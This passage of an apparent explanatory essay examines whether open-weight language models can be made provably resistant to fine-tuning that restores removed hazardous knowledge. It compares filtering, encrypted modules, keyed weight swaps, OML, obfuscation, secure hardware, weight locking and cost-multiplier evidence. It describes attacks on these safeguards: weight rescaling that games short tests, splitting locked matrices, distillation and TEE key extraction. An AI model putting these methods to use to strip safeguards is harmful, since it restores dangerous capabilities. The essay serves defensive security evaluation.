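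|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

On the training questions, the filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one after rescaling (69.3% versus 68.9%). Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction made it appear more resistant than the released filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had been trained on all the harmful text. A developer could therefore pass a short test of this kind by rescaling the weights before release.

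The paper's introduction calls O'Brien and colleagues' tamper-resistance results "simply artifacts of the parameterization" and suggests that filtering may offer little or no resistance once the parameterization is taken into account. Later the paper is more cautious. It limits the finding to these runs and this budget, and describes the theorems as a limit on certificates, not on the usefulness of filtering.

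The evidence better supports the more cautious claim. On held-out questions, which come closer to testing whether knowledge was restored, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered model 60.0%. Rescaling closed about 60% of the original 14.7-point gap. The remaining six points could be noise, since the filtered runs had a standard deviation of five points, but these results don't show that filtering had no effect. The comparison also uses a favourable scaling for the filtered model and leaves the unfiltered one as released. Measuring what filtering adds would require comparing the two models, each at its own fastest scaling.

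The attack was also short, at 293 steps. O'Brien's group trained for about 9,300, some 32 times as many, so the test doesn't show whether the two models would stay level over a longer attack. Plain gradient descent is also unusually sensitive to rescaling. Adam adjusts for the size of the gradients, so at α = 8 the relative speed would change by a factor closer to 8 than 64. The paper notes that other optimisers need their own analysis.

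Still, rescaling takes almost no compute, so an attacker has no reason not to try it. Until someone repeats the longer attacks with the weights rescaled, the finding weakens any claim about how many steps a filtered model withstands.

The same paper proves that if the gradient stays large enough relative to the remaining loss, each update removes at least a fixed share of that loss. This puts an upper limit on how long an attacker needs. At a share of 1%, 230 updates are enough to cut the loss to a tenth. A certificate would instead have to prove that no update in any permitted attack can remove more than some small share. According to the paper, measuring the model at release isn't enough for this, because the features change as training continues.

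### Why a bound over all algorithms is harder

Even if someone proved a lower bound for every gradient-based attack, it might not cover other algorithms. A standard illustration is the parity problem, where each example is a string of 128 bits, labelled by whether a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of 1s. In the 1990s Michael Kearns proved that methods which learn only from slightly inaccurate averages over many examples, roughly as noisy gradient training does, need exponentially many such averages to learn parity. But an attacker with a little over 128 clean examples can treat them as simultaneous equations and solve for the subset in about two million operations.

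Mathematicians are far from being able to prove a bound that covers every algorithm and relies on no unproved assumption. One measure of a computation is the number of two-input logic gates it needs. For an explicitly described problem whose answers are easy to check, the best proved lower bound is only about 3.1 gates per bit of input, published by Jiatu Li and Tianqi Yang in 2022. A 16-gigabyte model is about 1.3 × 10^11 bits long, so a bound that strong on restoring a capability would require only about 4 × 10^11 gates, which is less work than a modern chip does in a second. The 500-step attack, by comparison, takes 10^17 floating-point operations. For one fixed model, no such bound can hold anyway, because a program could store the answer.

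Cryptographers get around this by assuming that some problem is hard, and in 1989 Kearns and Leslie Valiant did the same for learning. In one of their problems, each example is a number encrypted with RSA, and its label is the last bit of the original number. Anybody can make unlimited labelled examples by picking numbers and encrypting them with the public key. So a program that learned to predict the labels could read the last bit of any encrypted number, and cryptographers already knew how to use that ability to break RSA. If RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the labels much better than by guessing. Kearns and Valiant showed that a shallow neural network with the right weights could solve some problems of this kind.

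A tamper-resistance claim would need this type of result, because it covers every efficient learner, including ones nobody has thought of. But the problem is hard to learn because someone built it around a secret key. Virology has no such key, and its textbooks are written to make it easier to learn. An unfiltered model learns it through ordinary training, which proves that a learner exists within the retraining budget. The attacker also starts with a model that knows a lot of related biology, while Kearns and Valiant's learner starts with only the examples.

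Worst-case results are even weaker for this purpose. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network of just three neurons can fit a set of examples is NP-complete, so nobody is likely to find a fast method that works on every set. Yet companies train networks with billions of weights every day. The theorem implies that some sets of examples are hard to fit, but it is no reason to think that a collection of biology papers is one of them.

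Although a developer can't choose how hard biology is to learn, it can add an artificially hard problem to the release, for instance by encrypting some of the weights, which requires someone to keep the key secret.

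## Encryption, obfuscation and secure hardware: guarantees that rest on a secret

A developer can encrypt part of a model before publishing it, and the cipher's security then covers every attacker with less than a given amount of computing power. Testing against a suite of attacks can't provide that guarantee. But a cipher only stops people from reading the encrypted weights. They can still learn the same subject elsewhere, so the developer's claim depends on whether an attacker needs those particular weights.

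### A model with one encrypted module

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) train models whose sensitive knowledge sits mostly in removable parts. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to every layer for each sensitive subject. The virology module always learns from virology text, while the rest of the model (the core) learns from it only about half the time. They designed GRAM to let a developer offer different capabilities to different users without training a separate model for each. A developer could also publish the core, encrypt the virology module with AES, and give the key only to approved laboratories.

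In their model with 800 million parameters, each module has 49.2 million, or about 98 megabytes at 16 bits each. To see what encryption guarantees, suppose an attacker restores the capability more often from the core and the encrypted module than from the core and an encrypted file of zeros. Somebody could then use this attacker to win the left-or-right game described earlier. They would submit the module and an equally long file of zeros, pass the referee's encrypted result to the attacker along with the core, and run the capability test on whatever came back. A pass would be a hint that the referee had encrypted the module. Since anyone can make an encrypted file of zeros at home, it gives the attacker no help, and so:

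Pr[restored from core + encrypted module] ≤ Pr[restored from core alone] + ε

Here ε bounds an attacker's advantage against the cipher. For an attacker who can do 2^88 AES computations, it is about 2^-40, as calculated earlier, ignoring small constants. The argument is a reduction, and it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

However, the first term on the right can be any probability. If fine-tuning the core on virology papers works nine times in ten, the formula limits the attacker's chance of success to nine in ten plus one in a trillion. The cipher guarantees only that publishing the encrypted module adds almost nothing to the attacker's chance of success.

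Roland and colleagues tested how well the model without a module resists fine-tuning, using 512 passages, or about half a million tokens, on the missing subject. It held up about as well as a model trained on filtered data, and much better than one that had gone through unlearning. They still expect partial recovery if the attacker has much more data or compute. Each module originally learned from about 40 million tokens, roughly 80 times as many as the attacker had in this test, and training went through most of that text about three times. An attacker who repeated this on the published core would need

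6 × (8 × 10^8) × (3 × 4 × 10^7) ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 2^59

That takes a little over an hour on one H100 chip at the speed assumed earlier, whereas finding the AES key by trial takes about 2^127 computations. Any module that passes the test will do, so the attacker doesn't need to reproduce the developer's module.

### What a reduction could reduce to

A developer might want a second reduction that covers the core. It would have to show that anyone who restores virology within some budget could also solve a hard problem, such as factoring a large number.

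Suppose ordinary fine-tuning on virology papers restores the capability using 2^59 FLOP. The reduction turns every successful attack into a way to factor the number, so anyone could factor it by fine-tuning the model and applying the reduction, using about 2^59 operations plus whatever the reduction adds. Either factoring that number was never hard at this budget, or the reduction doesn't exist. Cryptographers choose problems that they believe nobody can solve even with 2^100 operations. Anyone with enough text can retrain a model like the small Llama 3 using about 2^79 FLOP, so no reduction that covers budgets up to that amount could rest on a problem that hard.

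In Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme, an eavesdropper can learn about the message only through the numbers that hide it, so a successful attack must reveal something about those numbers. But a virology textbook contains nothing about the developer's hard problem, so a student can learn from it without solving that problem.

If the developer instead assumed directly that relearning virology takes more than the stated budget, they would be assuming the whole claim they need to prove, and their evidence for it would still be a list of failed attacks.

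That assumption can be weak for biology models trained on DNA sequences. Developers often leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking* that attackers can easily get around this by fine-tuning on abundant viral data.

### Knowledge that really is secret

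The argument is weaker when the attacker has no other source for the knowledge. The Tiered Language Models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) are a useful comparison. Every weight is public, as is a normal way of running the model. A secret key lists pairs of attention heads and neurons to swap between layers, affecting about 5% of the parameters. After the swaps, the same weights behave as a different model with extra abilities.

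The method pretrains both arrangements together, then fine-tunes only the swappable 5%, using the keyed arrangement and penalising any change in the public model's answers. The extra pretraining can add as little as about 5% to the computation.

The experiments covered three kinds of private knowledge. After fine-tuning on 4 billion tokens of Spanish, a model with 650 million parameters improved at Spanish only with the key. Instruction-following also appeared only with the key. A smaller model memorised the ages, professions, hobbies and salaries of 400 invented people. It recalled all of these details with the key and none without it.

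An attacker without the key can still get a Spanish-speaking model by fine-tuning the public arrangement on Spanish text from the web. But an attacker can't look up the salary of an invented person, and would have to find the key or get the original data to learn it. Dangerous knowledge probably falls somewhere in between, because some of it is in public textbooks and some, such as a laboratory's unpublished results, may exist in only a few places.

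El Feghali and colleagues report that the method resists attempts to extract the private abilities by fine-tuning and withstands theft of part of the key. Their evidence is experimental, and they don't seem to offer a reduction from a standard hard problem. A huge number of possible swaps doesn't make the method secure by itself, since double DES was much weaker than its number of keys suggested.

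*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes a method that weakens chosen parts of one model differently for each user. Its main test has 10^84 possible settings, about 2^279, but an attacker who downloaded the weights would just use the full-strength setting. Vanagas and colleagues therefore assume that users can only send queries.

### Permission for every answer

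In *OML* (short for open-access, monetizable and loyal), Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) try to let people run a model on their own computers while its owner controls each use. To ask a question x, the user sends the owner h(x), a short code computed from x. The owner signs the code with a secret key and returns a permission token. The model should answer as the original would if the token is valid, and poorly if it is not.

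If h hides the question, the user keeps their privacy, but the owner can't refuse dangerous questions. The owner can only count how many questions a user asks or cut that user off.

Cheng and colleagues define two games. In both, the attacker receives the protected model and up to N authorised answers. To win the extraction game, the attacker must build a standalone copy that answers a fresh question nearly as well as the original. To win the forgery game, the attacker must produce a token that works for a fresh question. A scheme is secure if no attacker running for time t wins with more than a stated probability.

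These definitions come fairly close to a concrete security claim because they include time, queries and a probability of success. But they don't limit the outside data an attacker can use, and they define success as copying the owner's model. Restoring knowledge of a missing subject would therefore count as success only if the original model had that knowledge.

The owner has to make the token check inseparable from the model's computation, because anyone with the file could delete a separate check that ran before the model. Cheng and colleagues consider several ways to do this, discussed below.

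No version can allow unlimited answers, because an attacker could eventually train a copy on them. The paper gives a number of answers that is enough, where C is a constant and δ is the chance that the copy fails:

N ≥ C × (complexity of the model class + log(1/δ)) / error²

Halving the acceptable error quadruples this number. The owner must keep N below it, but that isn't enough, because the formula doesn't rule out an attacker who needs fewer answers.

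The paper makes a stronger claim for a mixed design called Melange, which encrypts some layers and obfuscates the rest. It argues that the encrypted layers force the attacker to buy a minimum number of answers from the owner, "no matter how clever and how powerful the attacker is". At one cent an answer, a minimum of a million answers would cost $10,000. But like the results discussed earlier, such lower bounds usually apply only to the worst case. An attacker can start with the obfuscated layers or another company's model, and can train on ordinary text without paying the owner.

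OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues built, detects unauthorised use but doesn't prevent it. It trains a model to give secret responses to secret prompts. An inspector can use these pairs, called fingerprints, to test whether a public service is running the model without permission. Even if a company gets permission for 98.6% of its answers, an inspector with 1,024 independent fingerprints would detect the violation with a probability above 99.9999%. Inspectors can't test a copy that an attacker runs privately, so fingerprints can help enforce a licence but do little against somebody designing a pathogen at home.

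### Obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it still works but its code reveals as little as possible. Ideally, having the code would be no more useful than being able to choose inputs and see the outputs. If a developer could obfuscate a whole model this well, an attacker couldn't fine-tune the hidden weights and would have to train another model on the obfuscated model's outputs or start from a different model.

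In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can scramble every program so that its code reveals only what running it would. Suppose program A outputs a secret value β when given a secret password α, and 0 for any other input. Program B takes any program as its input, runs it on α and reports whether it outputs β. Anyone with A's code, however scrambled, can feed it to B and get a yes. Someone who can only run A on inputs of their choice would have to guess α to learn this. The proof combines A and B into a single program that no method can hide. It doesn't show that neural networks in particular are impossible to hide.

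The same paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody should be able to tell which one the obfuscated code came from. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this for general programs, assuming that four reasonably well-studied problems are hard. This kind of obfuscation remains far too slow for large models.

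Cheng and colleagues use this goal in a theorem stating that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists for the type of model, a secure version of OML exists too. The part of the proof about forging tokens is persuasive, because a working token must contain a valid signature, so forging one requires breaking the signature scheme.

The other part, about extracting the model, seems to have a gap. Its claimed contradiction is that a method for removing the permission check from one obfuscated version would also work on another. But this is consistent with indistinguishability, which only requires an attack to work equally well on both versions. The proof would need to introduce a version from which nobody could extract the model, then show that the attacker can't tell the two versions apart.

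Ordinary commercial obfuscation renames parts of the program, adds fake branches and inserts extra layers. It is inexpensive, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to break it eventually. Yang's group broke TaylorMLP with few resources, which illustrates the risk of relying on obfuscation.

### Computing on encrypted weights

Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In OML's version, the owner publishes encrypted weights and the user encrypts a question. The user's computer produces an encrypted answer, and the owner, who has the only decryption key, decrypts it if the user has permission. Security depends on the standard assumption that equations containing small random errors are hard to solve.

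The computation typically takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as long as usual, so an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

The owner also has to check what it decrypts. The weights and questions are encrypted with the same public key, so a user with a valid token could submit an encrypted weight in place of an answer and get back the decrypted weight. Cheng and colleagues list proof that the user followed the procedure as optional, but the scheme appears insecure without it.

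With functional encryption, the owner encrypts the user's question, and the user's copy of the model computes a readable answer without revealing the weights. This can also hide the model's architecture. However, current methods handle only a small set of functions and are too inefficient for large models.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to inspect. The chip also provides attestation, a signed statement identifying the program it is running. A developer can publish encrypted weights and send the decryption key only to a chip whose statement identifies an approved program. That program could require permission for each answer. It could also allow fine-tuning but reject forbidden text, so that a hospital, for example, could adapt the model to its paperwork.

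Secure hardware is much faster than homomorphic encryption. When Cheng and colleagues wrote, commercial versions worked only on general-purpose processors, but cloud companies have since begun renting out Nvidia AI chips that include it.

The guarantee depends on the chipmaker as well as on a cipher. Attackers have physical access to the hardware, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a history of design flaws and of attacks that infer secrets from memory or timing. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read a server's memory traffic and extract attestation keys. Anyone with such a key can make an ordinary computer look like an approved one. A claim based on secure hardware should therefore include the cost of physical attacks, which a budget of compute, data and queries leaves out.

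### Weight locking

Weight locking has no key, despite its name. Karatzikos and colleagues locked Evo-1, an open-weight model of DNA, using SpecDef, a method from Rosati and colleagues that disrupts training by enlarging some of a matrix's singular values. They attacked the locked model with ordinary fine-tuning, small add-ons and methods meant to undo the lock, then tested it on three tasks about viruses that infect humans.

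After ordinary fine-tuning of all its weights, the strongly locked model was worse than the original at predicting whether a virus causes disease and which hosts it infects. Training a small add-on didn't help the attacker either. But an attacker who knew about the lock could split the altered matrices into chains of two, three or five layers, as Rosati and colleagues had proposed. Fine-tuning then restored the ability to predict whether a virus causes disease, though it took more compute.

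Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the developer must assume the attacker knows the method. The lock therefore protects against accidental or careless fine-tuning, but its only protection against anyone else is the extra compute needed to undo it.

### Authorised users and open weights

An approved user might also be the attacker. As Yang and colleagues note, an attacker whose only limit is polynomial running time can distil a released model by training another model on its answers. The schemes above can limit the number of answers but can't stop an approved user from saving them. For a virology capability, an approved laboratory would ask many of the same questions as a thief.

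Hiding the weights also makes a model much less open. Cheng and colleagues classify an obfuscated model as neither transparent nor modifiable, although people can still run it locally. The table shows how each proposal answers these questions.

| Proposal | What must stay secret | Can an authorised user distil it? | Can an attacker fine-tune around it? | Is it still open-weight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
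| Encrypted module | The module's key | Yes, or simply share the decrypted module | Yes, by training the core | Only the core |
| Tiered Language Models | The list of swaps | Yes | Yes for public subjects, but not for private facts | Yes, though the private abilities need a key |
| OML 1.0 | The fingerprints | Yes | Yes, since it only detects misuse | Yes |
| Obfuscated model | The owner's signing key | Yes, up to the limit on answers | Not directly, if the obfuscation holds | No |
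| Homomorphic encryption | The owner's decryption key | Yes, from the decrypted answers | Only if the owner decrypts the altered model's answers | No |
| Secure hardware | Keys inside the chip | Yes, from the answers | Only if the hardware fails or the program allows it | No |
| Weight locking | Nothing | Yes, but everyone has the weights anyway | Yes, by adding layers | Yes, but harder to adapt |

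## Weaker claims that evidence can support

A developer who publishes all of a model's weights has no key to withhold, and nobody has proved a minimum amount of work for restoring a missing capability. The developer can still make a weaker claim and support it with evidence. Cryptographers also make weaker claims, both for systems that only have to make abuse take a lot of work and for systems whose security nobody can prove.

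### Raising the price of an attack

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed that a sender's computer solve a small puzzle for each email and that the recipient's computer discard any email without a solution. In one example, the puzzle takes ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but one computer would need about 116 days to send a million messages.

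The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once must take about as much effort per puzzle as solving one. Such puzzles later became known as proofs of work, and Bitcoin uses them.

In 1974 Ralph Merkle used a limited margin between honest parties' work and an eavesdropper's to let two strangers agree on a secret key. One of them sends n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve and contains a label and a key. The other solves one at random and announces its label, so both know which key to use. An eavesdropper has to solve about half the puzzles to find that key. If n is a billion, each honest party does about a billion steps, which takes one second, while the eavesdropper needs about 5 × 10^17 steps, or about 16 years on the same computer. A thousand computers would finish in about six days.

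*Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) proved that no key agreement protocol built only on an idealised hash function can do better than Merkle's. If the honest parties use the function n times, an attacker can always break the protocol with about n² uses. Fine-grained cryptography studies margins of this size, often starting from problems whose best known algorithms take, for example, about n² steps.

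For a published model, a claim of moderate hardness would be that the best known attack requires m times the resources of the best known attack on some comparison model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report such a multiplier. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models from scratch on web text, after removing the 20% of the text that came from the most strongly medical documents. Every 50 training steps, they also took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed text until it predicted that text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions.

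| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20 times |

Twenty times sounds like a lot, but Glarou and Jaggi describe these budgets as small in absolute terms. For the largest model, the usual formula gives

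6 × (1.03 × 10^9) × (2.09 × 10^6) ≈ 1.3 × 10^16 FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier, that is about a minute and a half on one H100 chip, compared with about five seconds for the model with filtering alone.

A cost multiplier deters only people who can't or won't pay the higher price. A 20-fold increase raises the cost of a $2 attack to $40, which would stop almost nobody, and that of a $5,000 attack to $100,000, which would stop most individuals but not a well-funded group. A developer should therefore always publish the absolute cost next to the multiplier.

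Spammers are also easier to deter than people who tamper with models. A spammer must solve a computational puzzle for every message, but only the first attacker has to do the work of restoring a capability. If someone finds a shortcut for an email puzzle, Dwork and Naor expect little harm, because the mail system can switch to another puzzle. A developer can't switch the protection on a model that has already been published.

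Merkle's margin also grows as the honest parties do more work, but a developer can't count on this because of the retraining ceiling described earlier.

The multiplier may matter more for data than for compute. Two million tokens of medical text are easy to find, but if usable text on a subject is scarce, needing 20 times as much could be a serious obstacle. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the need to obtain training data can slow attackers.

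### Public challenges

In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), Naor argued that people can evaluate a security assumption only if there is some way to show that it is false. He prefers a public challenge, in which the designer publishes a puzzle that anyone who can break the assumption, and nobody else, could solve. He ranks assumptions partly by how much work it takes to check a solution.

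Factoring is the classic example. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of large numbers, each the product of two primes, and offered prizes for factoring them. Anyone could check a solution by multiplying the two primes. Someone factored the smallest number, which had 330 bits, after a few weeks. The company withdrew the prizes in 2007, but people kept factoring the numbers, and by 2020 they had reached 829 bits. The record gives users a rough idea of how the difficulty rises with the length of the number.

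A developer could run a similar contest by publishing a model, an attack budget, the pass marks T and u, and a reward. Checking an entry would be harder than multiplying two primes. The referee can quickly test whether the submitted weights have the capability, but can't tell from them how much compute or data the entrant used, and the entrant might have submitted another company's model. So entrants would have to submit their attack, and the referee would have to rerun it from the released weights.

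Naor calls assumptions that need this kind of check "somewhat falsifiable", the weakest of his three categories. He puts the usual security assumption for ciphers such as AES in the same category, so the label is not a serious criticism. The check is quick if the budget is small. Repeating the 500-step attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take about twelve minutes on one chip, but an attack that used 1% of that model's pretraining compute would take about 20 months.

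An unbroken challenge is weak evidence if few people have tried to break it. Naor acknowledges that his categories ignore the history of attempts to break an assumption, but adds that challenges can help create that history. A developer should therefore publish the failed entries and the budget each one used.

The method works less well for the capabilities that matter most. A contest to restore a model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous would pay people to build what the developer wants to prevent, and publishing the winning entry would make that capability available to everyone. The developer has two ways to avoid this, and both have drawbacks.

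The developer could hold the contest in private, with approved entrants and a trusted referee who announces only whether an attack succeeded and what resources it took. Outsiders would have to trust the referee's report, and fewer people would attempt an attack. Naor prefers challenges whose solutions anyone can check, partly because a trusted party might leak the solution.

The other option is a public contest on a harmless subject, such as medicine in the DETER experiments. Anyone could enter and check the results, but the contest would test the developer's method and not the dangerous capability. Glarou and Jaggi warn that their results may not carry over to hazardous capabilities, other subjects or larger models. A developer could run both contests and look for attacks that work in only one.

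### Attack-cost curves

Passing a test at one attack budget doesn't show that a model would pass at a slightly larger one. An attack-cost curve gives, for every budget, the best score that any known attack has reached within that budget while keeping the model useful. For example, suppose one attack reaches 40% with 10^16 FLOP, a second reaches 58% with 10^17, and a third reaches 52% with 10^18. The curve stays at 58% at 10^18 because an attacker with the larger budget can still use the second attack.

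Zloczower and colleagues plotted curves for each of their attacks and recommend attacking an undefended model the same way for comparison. The horizontal gap between the two curves at each score is the multiplier.

The last point on a run isn't always the attacker's best. In the attack on Qwen3-8B with the VAA defence at the highest learning rate, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255 over the run. An attacker would keep the most harmful copy that still passed the usefulness test, so the curve should use that copy.

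Testing a model only before an attack can be even more misleading. Glarou and Jaggi built two versions of their smallest model, one in which ordinary training and suppression shared the optimiser's running statistics and one in which they did not. Loss on medical text rose by 10.99 in the shared version and 0.47 in the separate version. The shared version therefore seemed much weaker at medicine, but attacking it took 1.62 times as much fine-tuning as attacking a model with filtering alone, compared with 1.66 times for the separate version. These results come from one fine-tuning run each, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared in the first few steps of the attack.

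A curve also depends on which attacks people have tried. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unlearning, plain gradient descent recovered nothing from any model, and the Adafactor optimiser ruined all of them. A curve based on those two attacks would make every model look secure. Some models resisted attackers who trained only on other material, but returned most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had the forgotten examples. The developer should therefore publish separate curves for attackers with and without text on the forbidden subject.

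Failed runs need careful labelling because an attack that misses its target within the step limit might still succeed with more steps. In one experiment, Rosati and colleagues gave each attack 500 steps to reach 70% accuracy and recorded those that fell short as "more than 500". Recovery times also differed between fourteen sets of weights with identical outputs, so a curve has to allow for the rescaling attacks described earlier.

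Like any attack suite, a curve covers only known attacks, which is its main weakness. It still gives readers more information than a single summary score, such as the tamper resistance integral, because they can look up the result at the budget they are worried about.

### Claims with an expiry date

Cryptographers expect attacks to get cheaper, so they recommend key lengths for particular years. Around 2000 Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul published a well-known set of recommendations. They assumed that 56-bit DES had been adequate until 1982, that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. Each doubling cancels out one bit of key, so an attacker gains about 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.77 bits a year. By 2010 that comes to

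56 + 28 × 0.77 ≈ 78 bits

For RSA they also allowed for better factoring methods, which make an attack cheaper even if computers stay the same.

A claim about a model can expire in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of computing halves every two years and better training methods halve the compute an attack needs every year. The cost of an attack then falls by 1.5 bits a year, so an attack that costs $100,000 today would cost about $4,400 in three years. Attacking the suppressed model costs 20 times as much as attacking the filtered one, a difference of about 4.3 bits, so in about three years it would cost what attacking the filtered model costs today.

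A developer could set a price threshold for an attack and publish an expiry date, the date when it forecasts that the price will fall below that threshold. An attacker can download the model and wait for that date, as a spy might record an encrypted message today hoping to read it in ten years. The expiry date is therefore useful mainly before release, when the developer can still decide that, for example, three years of protection isn't enough.

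The date is a forecast that assumes steady progress. A new attack could suddenly make the claim false, and another company's release could make it irrelevant. The developer should review the claim by that date, or sooner if either happens.

### One result, two claims

The DETER result shows how much the wording matters. A developer might summarise it like this:

> Restoring the missing medical knowledge takes at least 20 times as much fine-tuning as it would with data filtering alone.

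Glarou and Jaggi don't claim this, and their experiments can't support it, because "at least" covers every attack, including ones nobody has tried. A version that their evidence supports is longer:

In 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tested their own method on a 1.03-billion-parameter model that they had pretrained once. They fine-tuned it on public PubMed text, using the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest among those they tried. Averaged over three runs, the model needed 2.09 million tokens to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, compared with 0.10 million for a model protected by filtering alone. The tests covered fine-tuning attacks on this subject, not every way of modifying the weights.

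The second version specifies the type of attack, the search effort, the data, the date and the testers. The search effort could be more precise. Hossain and colleagues, for instance, report how many settings they tried, which lets readers compare searches. The designers tested their own method, which also matters because outside researchers have often broken defences that passed their designers' tests.

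The multiplier of 20 is the ratio of the effort required by the best-known attacks on the two models, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. A better attack on the suppressed model would lower it, and a better attack on the filtered model would raise it. The figure of 2.09 million tokens is firmer because it is an upper bound on what an attacker needs, at least on average.

The second version also depends on how the researchers measured recovery. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to about 16 million tokens, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone. But it did no worse than a model trained with token filtering, which hides individual medical words during training, even though suppression had taken about nine times as many tokens to undo on the PubMed measure. A developer concerned about a model's ability to answer medical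 questions should therefore also publish the curve for that test.
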